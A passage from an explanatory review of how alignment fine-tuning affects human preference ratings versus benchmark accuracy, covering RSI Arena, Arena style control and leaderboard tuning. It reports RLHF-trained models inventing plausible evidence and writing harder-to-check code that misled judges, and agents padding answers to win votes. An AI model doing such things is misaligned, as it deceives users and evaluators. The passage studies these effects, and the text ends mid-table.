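The clearest disagreement involved the small Tülu and a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. The GPT-4 judge favored the small Tülu, by 48.6% to 43.4%. But the large model scored 60% on GSM8K, against 25% for the small Tülu, and human judges marked more of its answers as acceptable. Unlike GPT-4, the human judges rated each answer on its own and could accept it only if it met the request without significant errors. Either the different judges or the different criteria could therefore explain why the human ratings agreed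 with the test results.

Wang and colleagues also found that tuning could raise test scores. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 31.5% to 44.8% on MMLU with no examples in the prompt, and from 10% to 25% on GSM8K with eight. The gains were smaller for larger models. At 65 billion parameters, the MMLU score rose by half a point and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell by 3.7 points. In reply to Gudibande and colleagues, they suggest that imitation data can bring real improvements if it covers a wide range of skills. The Tülu mixture included worked solutions and standard language tasks as well as chatbot conversations, so it was closer to the tests.

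### RSI Arena

These early studies used models that are now very weak, and none compared many assistants made from one base model using both benchmarks and a large number of human votes. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison as a by-product of testing whether AI systems could train other AI systems. Ten leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked as autonomous agents, and each turned the same base model into an assistant. The base model was Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B Base, an open model from NVIDIA with about 30 billion parameters.

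In Stage 1, from September 29 to October 5, 2026, each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code. They were told that people would judge the result, but were given no benchmark to aim for. All ten used instruction tuning on public data, and six then used preference tuning with DPO or similar methods. Four also used training data that programs had checked for correctness, so the experiment is mostly but not purely a test of alignment fine-tuning.

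Huang and colleagues measured capability as the fraction of a gap closed. The reference was NVIDIA Instruct, the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base, with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. For a model m and a benchmark b,

g = 100 × (score of m − score of base) / (score of NVIDIA Instruct − score of base).

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 14.6%, NVIDIA Instruct 66.0% and the model that GPT-6 Astra trained 46.0%. The Astra-trained model closed 31.4 of the 51.4 points between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, or 61% of the gap. Huang and colleagues calculated this percentage for 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led the base model by more than 10 points, and took the median as the model's progress. The median keeps one extreme result from dominating. For example, the model that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 trained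 closed 345% of the gap on AIME, a mathematics competition, where it scored 66.7% and NVIDIA Instruct scored 21.7%.

Some of this progress came from eliciting ability the base model already had. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the base model's 14.6% means that it often gave no readable answer. It had never learned to end a reply, so every agent had to train it to do so. The run that used the least GPU time also suggests this. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 hours of GPU time, but its model still closed 41% of the gap.

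Visitors to a website and to a language-modeling conference in San Francisco compared answers from pairs of unnamed models, as on Chatbot Arena. They could vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". Huang and colleagues discarded votes that came too fast for the voter to have read both answers. They converted the rest into preference ratings, with and without style control, which adjusts for length and formatting.

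### Stage 1: both quantities rise

All ten agents produced working assistants. The Astra-trained model did best, closing a median of 76% of the benchmark gap. Its rating was level with NVIDIA Instruct's with style control (1,095 to 1,094) but lower without it (1,161 to 1,182).

Models that made more progress on benchmarks also tended to receive higher human ratings. Across the ten models, the rank correlation was 0.73, or 0.72 with style control, which is above the threshold of about 0.65 needed to distinguish a correlation from chance in a sample this small. This is evidence against the view that people respond only to a model's manner.

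But three of the 12 benchmarks (WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge) use an AI judge to grade chat answers, so they partly measure preference. WildBench had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings, and Arena-Hard had 0.85. Recomputing each model's median from the published scores without these three lowers the correlation from 0.73 to about 0.53, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only ten models.

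The correlation between human ratings and scores on benchmarks with fixed answers varied widely. It was strong for scientific programming (0.82) and GPQA (0.77), absent for AIME (0.10) and slightly negative for HMMT (−0.30), another mathematics competition. The Muse-trained model had the best AIME score by far, but its human rating was eighth of ten with style control and ninth without it. It had learned to reason at great length before answering, but the website hid that reasoning, and voters saw little benefit from its mathematical ability. In 8.6% of its replies, the model reached its length limit and the site had to ask it for a final answer.

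Length predicted the ratings about as well as the benchmarks did. A model's median answer length correlated at 0.78 with its rating without style control. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. That share was 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

The experiment can't directly show whether tuning raised preference more than capability, because voters never rated the untuned base model. Without style control, the least popular assistant, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained, was 386 points behind NVIDIA Instruct, and a base model that doesn't stop when its answer is complete would surely have done no better. The Astra-trained model, the best of the assistants, was only 21 points behind. If the base model would have been at least 386 points behind, the Astra-trained model closed at least 95% of the preference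 gap, compared with 76% of the benchmark gap, so tuning probably raised its preference rating more than its capability. This rough estimate is fragile, because NVIDIA Instruct joined the voting late and its rating was uncertain by about 100 points in either direction.

### Stage 2: training on the votes

Each agent then received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, with the questions, both answers and the votes. It had three more days to improve the model. New visitors voted on the resulting models, with the unchanged NVIDIA Instruct as the common reference.

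Eight of the ten models narrowed their style-adjusted gap to NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain was 28 points. Benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 points of the gap. The rank correlation between the change in rating and the change in benchmark progress was −0.19, which amounts to no relation. Five of the models show how varied the results were:

| Agent that trained the model | Change in benchmark progress (points of the gap) | Style-adjusted rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct | Median answer length (tokens) |
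|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +4 | −207 → −35 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +1 | −160 → −62 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −18 | −92 → −24 | 342 → 460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +11 | +1 → +7 | 519 → 305 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | +4 | −69 → −83 | 335 → 322 |

The DeepSeek-trained model changed most. When it was 207 points behind, its expected share of votes against NVIDIA Instruct was

1/(1 + 10^(207/400)) = 1/(1 + 3.29) ≈ 23%.

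A model 35 points behind has an expected win share of 1/(1 + 1.22), or about 45%. These are the expected shares if the two models' answers had the same length and formatting, counting ties as half. Without style control, the gap shrank from 386 to 81 points, so the expected share rose from about 10% to 39%.

The model closed 83% of its remaining gap to NVIDIA Instruct in style-adjusted rating (172 of 207 points). On benchmarks it closed about 7% of the remaining gap, raising the total share closed from 41% to 45%.

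Voters may have had good reason to prefer the longer answers. In Stage 1, a fifth of the model's answers were shorter than 150 characters, or about a sentence or two, and a person asking for advice can reasonably want more. The agent identified which answers won and repeated them 60 times in its new training data. Some of the added text was probably useful and some was probably padding, but the votes don't show how much of each there was.

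Other agents also noticed what voters rewarded, and one concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. Across the ten models, the published figures give a rank correlation between the change in median answer length and the change in rating of about 0.90 without style control and about 0.61 with it. Length can't explain all the rating changes, since the Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same length. The Astra-trained model's answers became two fifths shorter, and it held its position with style control but lost 72 points relative to NVIDIA Instruct without it.

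The lack of a relation between the two changes is weaker evidence than it may look, because benchmark scores moved too little for a correlation to detect much. The largest fall, in the MiniMax-trained model, was also partly a formatting artifact. The model omitted the required "Answer:" line from 80 of its 1,584 GPQA answers in Stage 1 and from 1,435 in Stage 2, so its score dropped from 48.3% to 4.7%. This drop probably does not reflect a loss of scientific knowledge. Without this model, the correlation is still close to zero.

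The human ratings also have wide margins of error, since they come from only 795 votes in Stage 1 and 1,096 in Stage 2, spread over 11 models. All ten gains depend on the Stage 1 rating of NVIDIA Instruct. If that rating was 30 points too high, which is well within its margin of error, the typical gain disappears and only five of the ten models improved. Such an error would shift all ten changes equally, so it would not affect their correlation with the benchmarks.

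The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the votes, because no group of agents had the extra three days without them. One agent, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, did not train on any of its comparisons, but its model still gained 68 points.

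## Whether tuning makes wrong answers more convincing

The votes in RSI Arena could not show whether longer replies had misled anyone, but judgments of correctness can. The number of errors that get past a reader depends on two things:

wrong answers accepted = wrong answers given × false positive rate.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and its readers accept half of those wrong answers, a false positive rate of 50%. They will believe 20 wrong answers. If tuning raises the false positive rate to 75% and the model still gets 40 questions wrong, they will believe 30. The model will seem more capable, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

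### Human judges before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both correctness and human approval on the same models before and after RLHF. They distinguish three rewards. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Human approval is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training signal is an automatic estimate of that judgment, usually from a reward model, because paying people to check every answer during training would cost too much.

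A model can learn to exploit flaws in the training signal. If only the reward model has those flaws, people will notice the bad answers and reject them. But a reward model learns from people, so it may share their weaknesses, such as a bias toward confident arguments or sycophancy. Answers that exploit a shared weakness would fool people too. Wen and colleagues predicted that approval would then rise without a matching rise in correctness, and that people would make more mistakes when judging answers.

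One of their two tasks was QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. They cut the four options for each question to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. They first tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments, then applied RLHF in two separate runs. One run used a task-specific reward model, trained on about 8,500 human verdicts on such arguments. The other used a general reward model, trained on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

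The other task was APPS, a set of hard programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, already tuned on sample solutions. No large collection of human verdicts on such programs existed, so the researchers watched how people checked them and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

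The programming run used no reward model, so it is closer to training on checkable tasks with a lax checker than to ordinary alignment fine-tuning.

Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. No judge knew which version of the model had produced an answer, and judges earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

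| Setup | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any setup. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's abstract writes as percentages. In relative terms, judges accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers on both tasks. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model missed.

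With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, worse than chance. They also seem to have become more suspicious of right answers. About half of the model's answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false positive rate should have added about 12 points to overall approval. Approval rose by only 6, so the judges must have approved fewer of the correct answers. RLHF therefore made this model's right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, rather than making all its answers more persuasive.

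Error rates rose for at least 71% of the judges in every setup, so the effect was not due to a few gullible ones. The judges also spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The programming result is statistically weaker because it comes from only ten judges and has a p-value of 0.049.

The judges' comments help explain how the answers misled them. The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes defended one option and then drifted to the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence was plausible and the arguments stayed consistent. When the model argued for a wrong answer about academic publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

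After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF version had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its tidy layout made the mistake easy to find.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, correctness rose and the false positive rate rose much less than before. On the reading task, the explanations remained unconvincing and judges often chose "unsure". The effect therefore depends on what the training rewards, not just on the use of reinforcement learning.

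### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During RLHF on the reading task, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified about 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the story.

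The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model could not check whether an answer was right, but it could still score how plausible the argument sounded. The model that Wen and colleagues released as their starting point already chose option B for 88.5% of questions. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the RLHF run, their models chose a single letter for about 98% of questions, regardless of the story.

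The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both networks the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

This comparison changes several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the shortened stories and uninformed reward model restored. Accuracy stayed near chance, which is good evidence that the missing text had stopped the original model from learning. But the pattern that had suggested the model was gaming its reward, with reward rising as accuracy fell, did not return. They write in their summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for that pattern. Their own result contradicts this, because the change of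 model and the smaller fixes had removed the pattern even with the information still missing.

The critique re-ran only one of the three setups, and no people judged the new model's answers, so the model's false positive rate is unknown. A model that is right more often could still be more convincing when it is wrong. If the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, judges would accept fewer wrong answers overall, about 20 in every 100 answers instead of about 24.

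Chandna and colleagues found milder faults in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code that is harder to check. They did not test whether this explains the result. It might explain why the programs became less readable, but not why the wrong ones passed the judges' own tests. That is more simply explained by the training signal, which rewarded passing easy tests.

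Wen's team replied that both features were realistic. They said that common training software shortens long inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person with too little time to check a long document. They still describe the misleading behavior as unintended, though they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

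The second point is somewhat persuasive, because reviewers often judge work without reading all of its sources. But the human judges in this experiment had the passage, and the paper did not mention that the reward model lacked it. The defense of the shortened stories is weaker. A model that isn't given the evidence it must argue from has a problem unrelated to flaws in human feedback, and a developer who noticed the problem would normally fix it.

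People did accept many more of the wrong answers after RLHF, but the conditions were unusual because the model mostly could not know the answer and the reward could not depend on it. Something similar may happen when developers train models on questions that neither the model nor its raters can answer. But 24 points is a poor estimate of RLHF's effect in ordinary use, and the experiment doesn't show that a typical assistant's errors are more convincing than those of the model it was tuned from.

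### Assertive and lengthy answers

Other experiments vary how an answer sounds without changing the training. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked several assistants for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, another rated their overall quality, and a third rated their assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rate.

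Crowd workers rated assertive answers as more accurate than cautious ones, but the researchers' own checks found the opposite. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their checks are not a perfectly neutral standard.

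Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, which could mean that people reward a confident tone or that good answers tend to sound confident. In a separate set of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would penalize refusals much more than falsehoods.

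Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is thin, and they call it preliminary. At the same level of rated quality, people found Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been through RLHF, more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had not. The two models also differ in size, base model and training data, any of which could explain the difference. Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitating ChatGPT made answers sound more authoritative comes from a cleaner comparison, but it concerns instruction tuning rather than RLHF.

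Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answer with the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to that answer. They then prompted the model to explain its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o on trivia.

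The study measures two gaps between people and models, one in calibration and one in discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the estimates into bands by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − accuracy in band b|,

where n_b is the number of estimates in band b and N is the total. If participants are 90% confident in a band of answers and only 50% of those are right, the band contributes a gap of 40 points, weighted by its size. For GPT-3.5, people's average error was about 29 points, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. On the multiple-choice questions, the error came mainly from overconfidence.

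The size of this error partly reflects the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its set correctly. A participant with a sensible view of the model's usual performance would therefore look overconfident on this set.

The discrimination gap doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on how people rank answers. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations mostly didn't convey it.

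Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In a second experiment, participants saw a long explanation, a short one, or just the answer with a statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, these were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. Confidence rose with each increase in length. But across all three models, people ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which is no real difference. The extra length that RSI Arena's voters rewarded could therefore raise belief in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

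People were much less confident in an answer after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the existing responses, keeping only those in which this wording matched the model's own probability, and both gaps narrowed. They didn't test this on new participants. The wording also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions, because they did no better than the model when they overruled it. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions.

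Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may cause the problem, since people prefer detailed explanations and training on their preferences would produce more of them. Another explanation they offer is that each model gave its answer before explaining it, and a text predictor tends to continue with words that support what it has just written. If that is the cause, a base model should do the same. The study didn't compare tuned models with base models, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

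### How often current models guess

The share of answers that are wrong also depends on whether a model answers at all when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, measures this with what the firm calls a "hallucination rate":

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

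A model that always guesses and never gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%, however much it knows. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which also had the second-highest accuracy on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

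A model that knows more can still make more false statements. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in the October results, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and guessed on about 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. A reader who believed every answer would learn somewhat more truths from Claude Fable 5.1, but also four or five times as many falsehoods.

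These rates can change sharply from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The 51% is not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions in October.

None of these figures isolates the effect of alignment fine-tuning. The models differ in their base models and in every later stage of training, and the test includes none of those base models. It also doesn't involve human readers, so it doesn't measure how many of the wrong guesses people would believe. A direct test would compare how often a base model and the assistant tuned from it admit ignorance, using a prompt that shows the base model how to decline. DeepMind found that Sparrow admitted ignorance less often after RLHF, but its comparison covered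 only questions about social stereotypes.

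## Length, formatting and what preference votes measure

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them spot errors. Length and layout may also affect preference votes. The best-known collection of these votes comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena before taking its current name in January 2026. Its organizers have tried to separate the effect of an answer's style on votes from the effect of its content. Their method offers a way to examine premise 3, that greater usefulness does not explain why people rate tuned models more highly.

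### How style control adjusts a rating

Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings come from a logistic regression in which the probability that model A beats model B is σ(β_A − β_B). Each β is a model's strength, and one unit of strength equals about 174 rating points.

The group that founded the site added four more terms in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They cover the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The probability that A wins becomes

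σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each z measures how far A exceeds B on one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature matters to voters. To calculate z, LMSYS takes

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

and rescales the result so that one unit is a standard deviation. Dividing by the sum makes 40 tokens against 20 a large difference and 520 against 500 a small one.

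Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 28% higher odds of winning, since e^0.249 ≈ 1.28. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

Suppose a terse model typically writes 200 tokens and a wordy one 600, and the wordy model leads by 30 rating points, so it should win about 54% of their votes. The relative difference in length is 400/800, or 0.5. If the standard deviation across all votes is 0.4, the wordy model is 1.25 standard deviations longer. Multiplying 1.25 by the regression's length coefficient, 0.249, gives 0.311, which is worth 54 rating points. The regression attributes those points to length, so the wordy model's lead of 30 becomes a deficit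 of 24. The terse model now ranks higher on the same votes, and its expected share would be 53% if both models wrote answers of the same length.

Similar reversals happened on the real leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. LMSYS cautioned that length may correlate with qualities the regression leaves out. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right, so the adjustment would penalize a model for reasoning well.

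### French votes and outside benchmarks

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied a broader version of the method to Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They collected 137,293 votes in which a visitor had picked a winner, and compared 116 models. Besides length and formatting, they measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. They calculated variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 tokens, which avoids penalizing long answers for repeating common words.

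With all these features in the regression, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning. The odds were 16.8% higher for the same difference in vocabulary variety and 8.3% higher for length. These effects are small for a single vote, raising the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 52.6% for bold text, 53.9% for vocabulary variety and 52.0% for length. The length figure is compatible with LMSYS's larger one because Zilinskas and colleagues used absolute rather than relative differences and included other measures that overlap with length.

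Small effects can still change a model's rank a lot when it writes in the same style every time and its competitors have similar ratings. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default, and in July 2026 it ranked GPT-5.3 first. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 rose from 28th to 2nd.

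The adjusted ranking needs independent support, because people who already thought GPT-5.3 was the stronger model will find it more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared three versions of the ranking with benchmarks that do not use votes. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
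| Epoch Capabilities Index (a broad composite) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

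Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six, though none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. If votes were a mixture of ability and irrelevant style, removing the style should have raised the correlations. On the Epoch index, the data are compatible with formatting control lowering the correlation by 0.08 or raising it by 0.05. The Epoch comparison also lacks GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, so it cannot show whether the most striking moves in the ranking were corrections. In RSI Arena, style control also left the correlation with benchmark progress almost unchanged.

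One likely reason is that better models also use more formatting. Across the French models, average use of bold text, lists and headers correlated at 0.60 with the raw rating. If so, adjusting for formatting also removes some information about ability, even if voters are wrong to care about formatting.

The comparison is a poor test of premise 3. Benchmarks with answer keys don't score layout, so they can't show whether a clear layout helps the reader or only impresses them. The comparison can test whether adjusted votes measure capability better than unadjusted votes, and so far they do not appear to.

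### Bias or a better answer

Voters respond to more than correctness. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes cast on LMArena between April and July 2025. These included 2,143 mathematics questions with a definite answer on which two AI graders agreed about both responses. Exactly one response was right in 23% of these cases, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. When a question has one right answer, a wrong response probably has no other merit that would justify preferring it.

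Voters still picked a winner 56% of the time when both responses were right, and 79% of the time when the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there". These choices are weaker evidence of bias. A reader can reasonably prefer one correct explanation to another, and arbitrary choices between two greetings will mostly cancel out unless the same style keeps winning.

There is also good reason to think voters reward length and formatting because they help. In the French data, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were short, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were long. Readers who want a complete answer would behave this way, because an extra paragraph adds more to a bare reply than to a thorough one. The value of formatting also seemed to depend on the task. Code blocks, which set program text apart from prose, were associated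 with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Bold text had no detectable benefit in translations, where it has little purpose. Voters who were simply impressed by formatting should favor it on every kind of request. These differences are only suggestive, though, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with untested keyword rules.

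Research on teaching materials also gives this view some support. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people, on average, remember material and apply it. However, those participants were learning from the material rather than choosing between two answers. Signals that help a student find the main point of a correct text could also draw attention to a false claim.

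The mathematics votes do not suggest that voters simply prefer longer responses either. When both responses were right and voters picked a winner, an AI grader described 50% of the winners as concise and 48% as elaborate. Style probably makes responses more helpful and also gets them credit they do not deserve, but the votes alone do not show how much of each occurs.

An experiment could separate the practical benefit of formatting from the appeal of its appearance by showing people the same answer in two layouts. For a question about combining two medicines safely, half of the participants would see plain paragraphs, and half would see the same words with headings and the doses in bold. Researchers would time how quickly each group finds the right dose, and separately ask people which layout they prefer when they see both. If people prefer the formatted version and also find the dose sooner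 with it, their preference reflects a real benefit. If they prefer it but do no better, the extra votes come from its appearance. Repeating the test with a wrong dose in the answer would show whether formatting also makes errors harder to notice.

Testing length needs a different design, because a longer answer usually has different content. Researchers could compare a short answer with two longer ones of equal length, one that adds useful content and one that only restates the short answer. If voters liked both long versions equally, they would be rewarding length itself. Zilinskas and colleagues call for experiments on layout that hold content fixed, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

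### Tuning a model for the votes

A developer who knows what voters like can aim for it directly. When Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. That score put it in second place. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

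LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained its models on test sets.

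The gap of 30 places shows how much a developer can gain in the ranking by choosing a different version of a model. It is less informative about premise 3. Many models had nearly equal scores, as The Decoder pointed out, so a modest difference in rating could cover many places. The ranking also does not show whether the experimental version solved more or fewer problems than the released one.

Style control moved the experimental Maverick only from second to fifth, so length and formatting, at least as LMArena measured them, do not explain most of the gap. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* therefore also adjusted for emoji and tone, and the model dropped in rank. Voters slightly favored cheerful answers over neutral ones. The number of emoji had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004 compared with 0.238 for length. The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards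 dominated by slop?*, blames voters' taste for long, chatty answers full of emoji, but these figures suggest that the emoji themselves won few votes.

Meta had also tested many versions privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the period before the Llama 4 release. They argued that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score will get an inflated rating, because the best score is partly luck. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

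Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. That margin implies a typical random error of about 11 points. The highest of 27 such scores is on average about two typical errors above the true value, so a developer who submitted 27 identical models and kept the best score could expect to gain roughly 20 points by luck.

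Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, so they showed no real difference. That is correct, but it does not answer the argument, because a developer would be exploiting random error. Arena's stronger point is that the gain from luck shrinks as the site collects new votes on the published model. It put the remaining gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also rejected a simulation by Singh and colleagues that showed a much larger gain, because they had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. Their paper gives that gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so neither figure deserves much weight.

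If a version scores higher because voters really like it more, new votes do not remove that gain. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. But if voters partly reward appearance, developers can also test 27 versions to find the one that looks most appealing, without further training.

Developers can learn from the votes and prompts as well. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. To see what such data could do, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on different mixtures, with the same amount of training:

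| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
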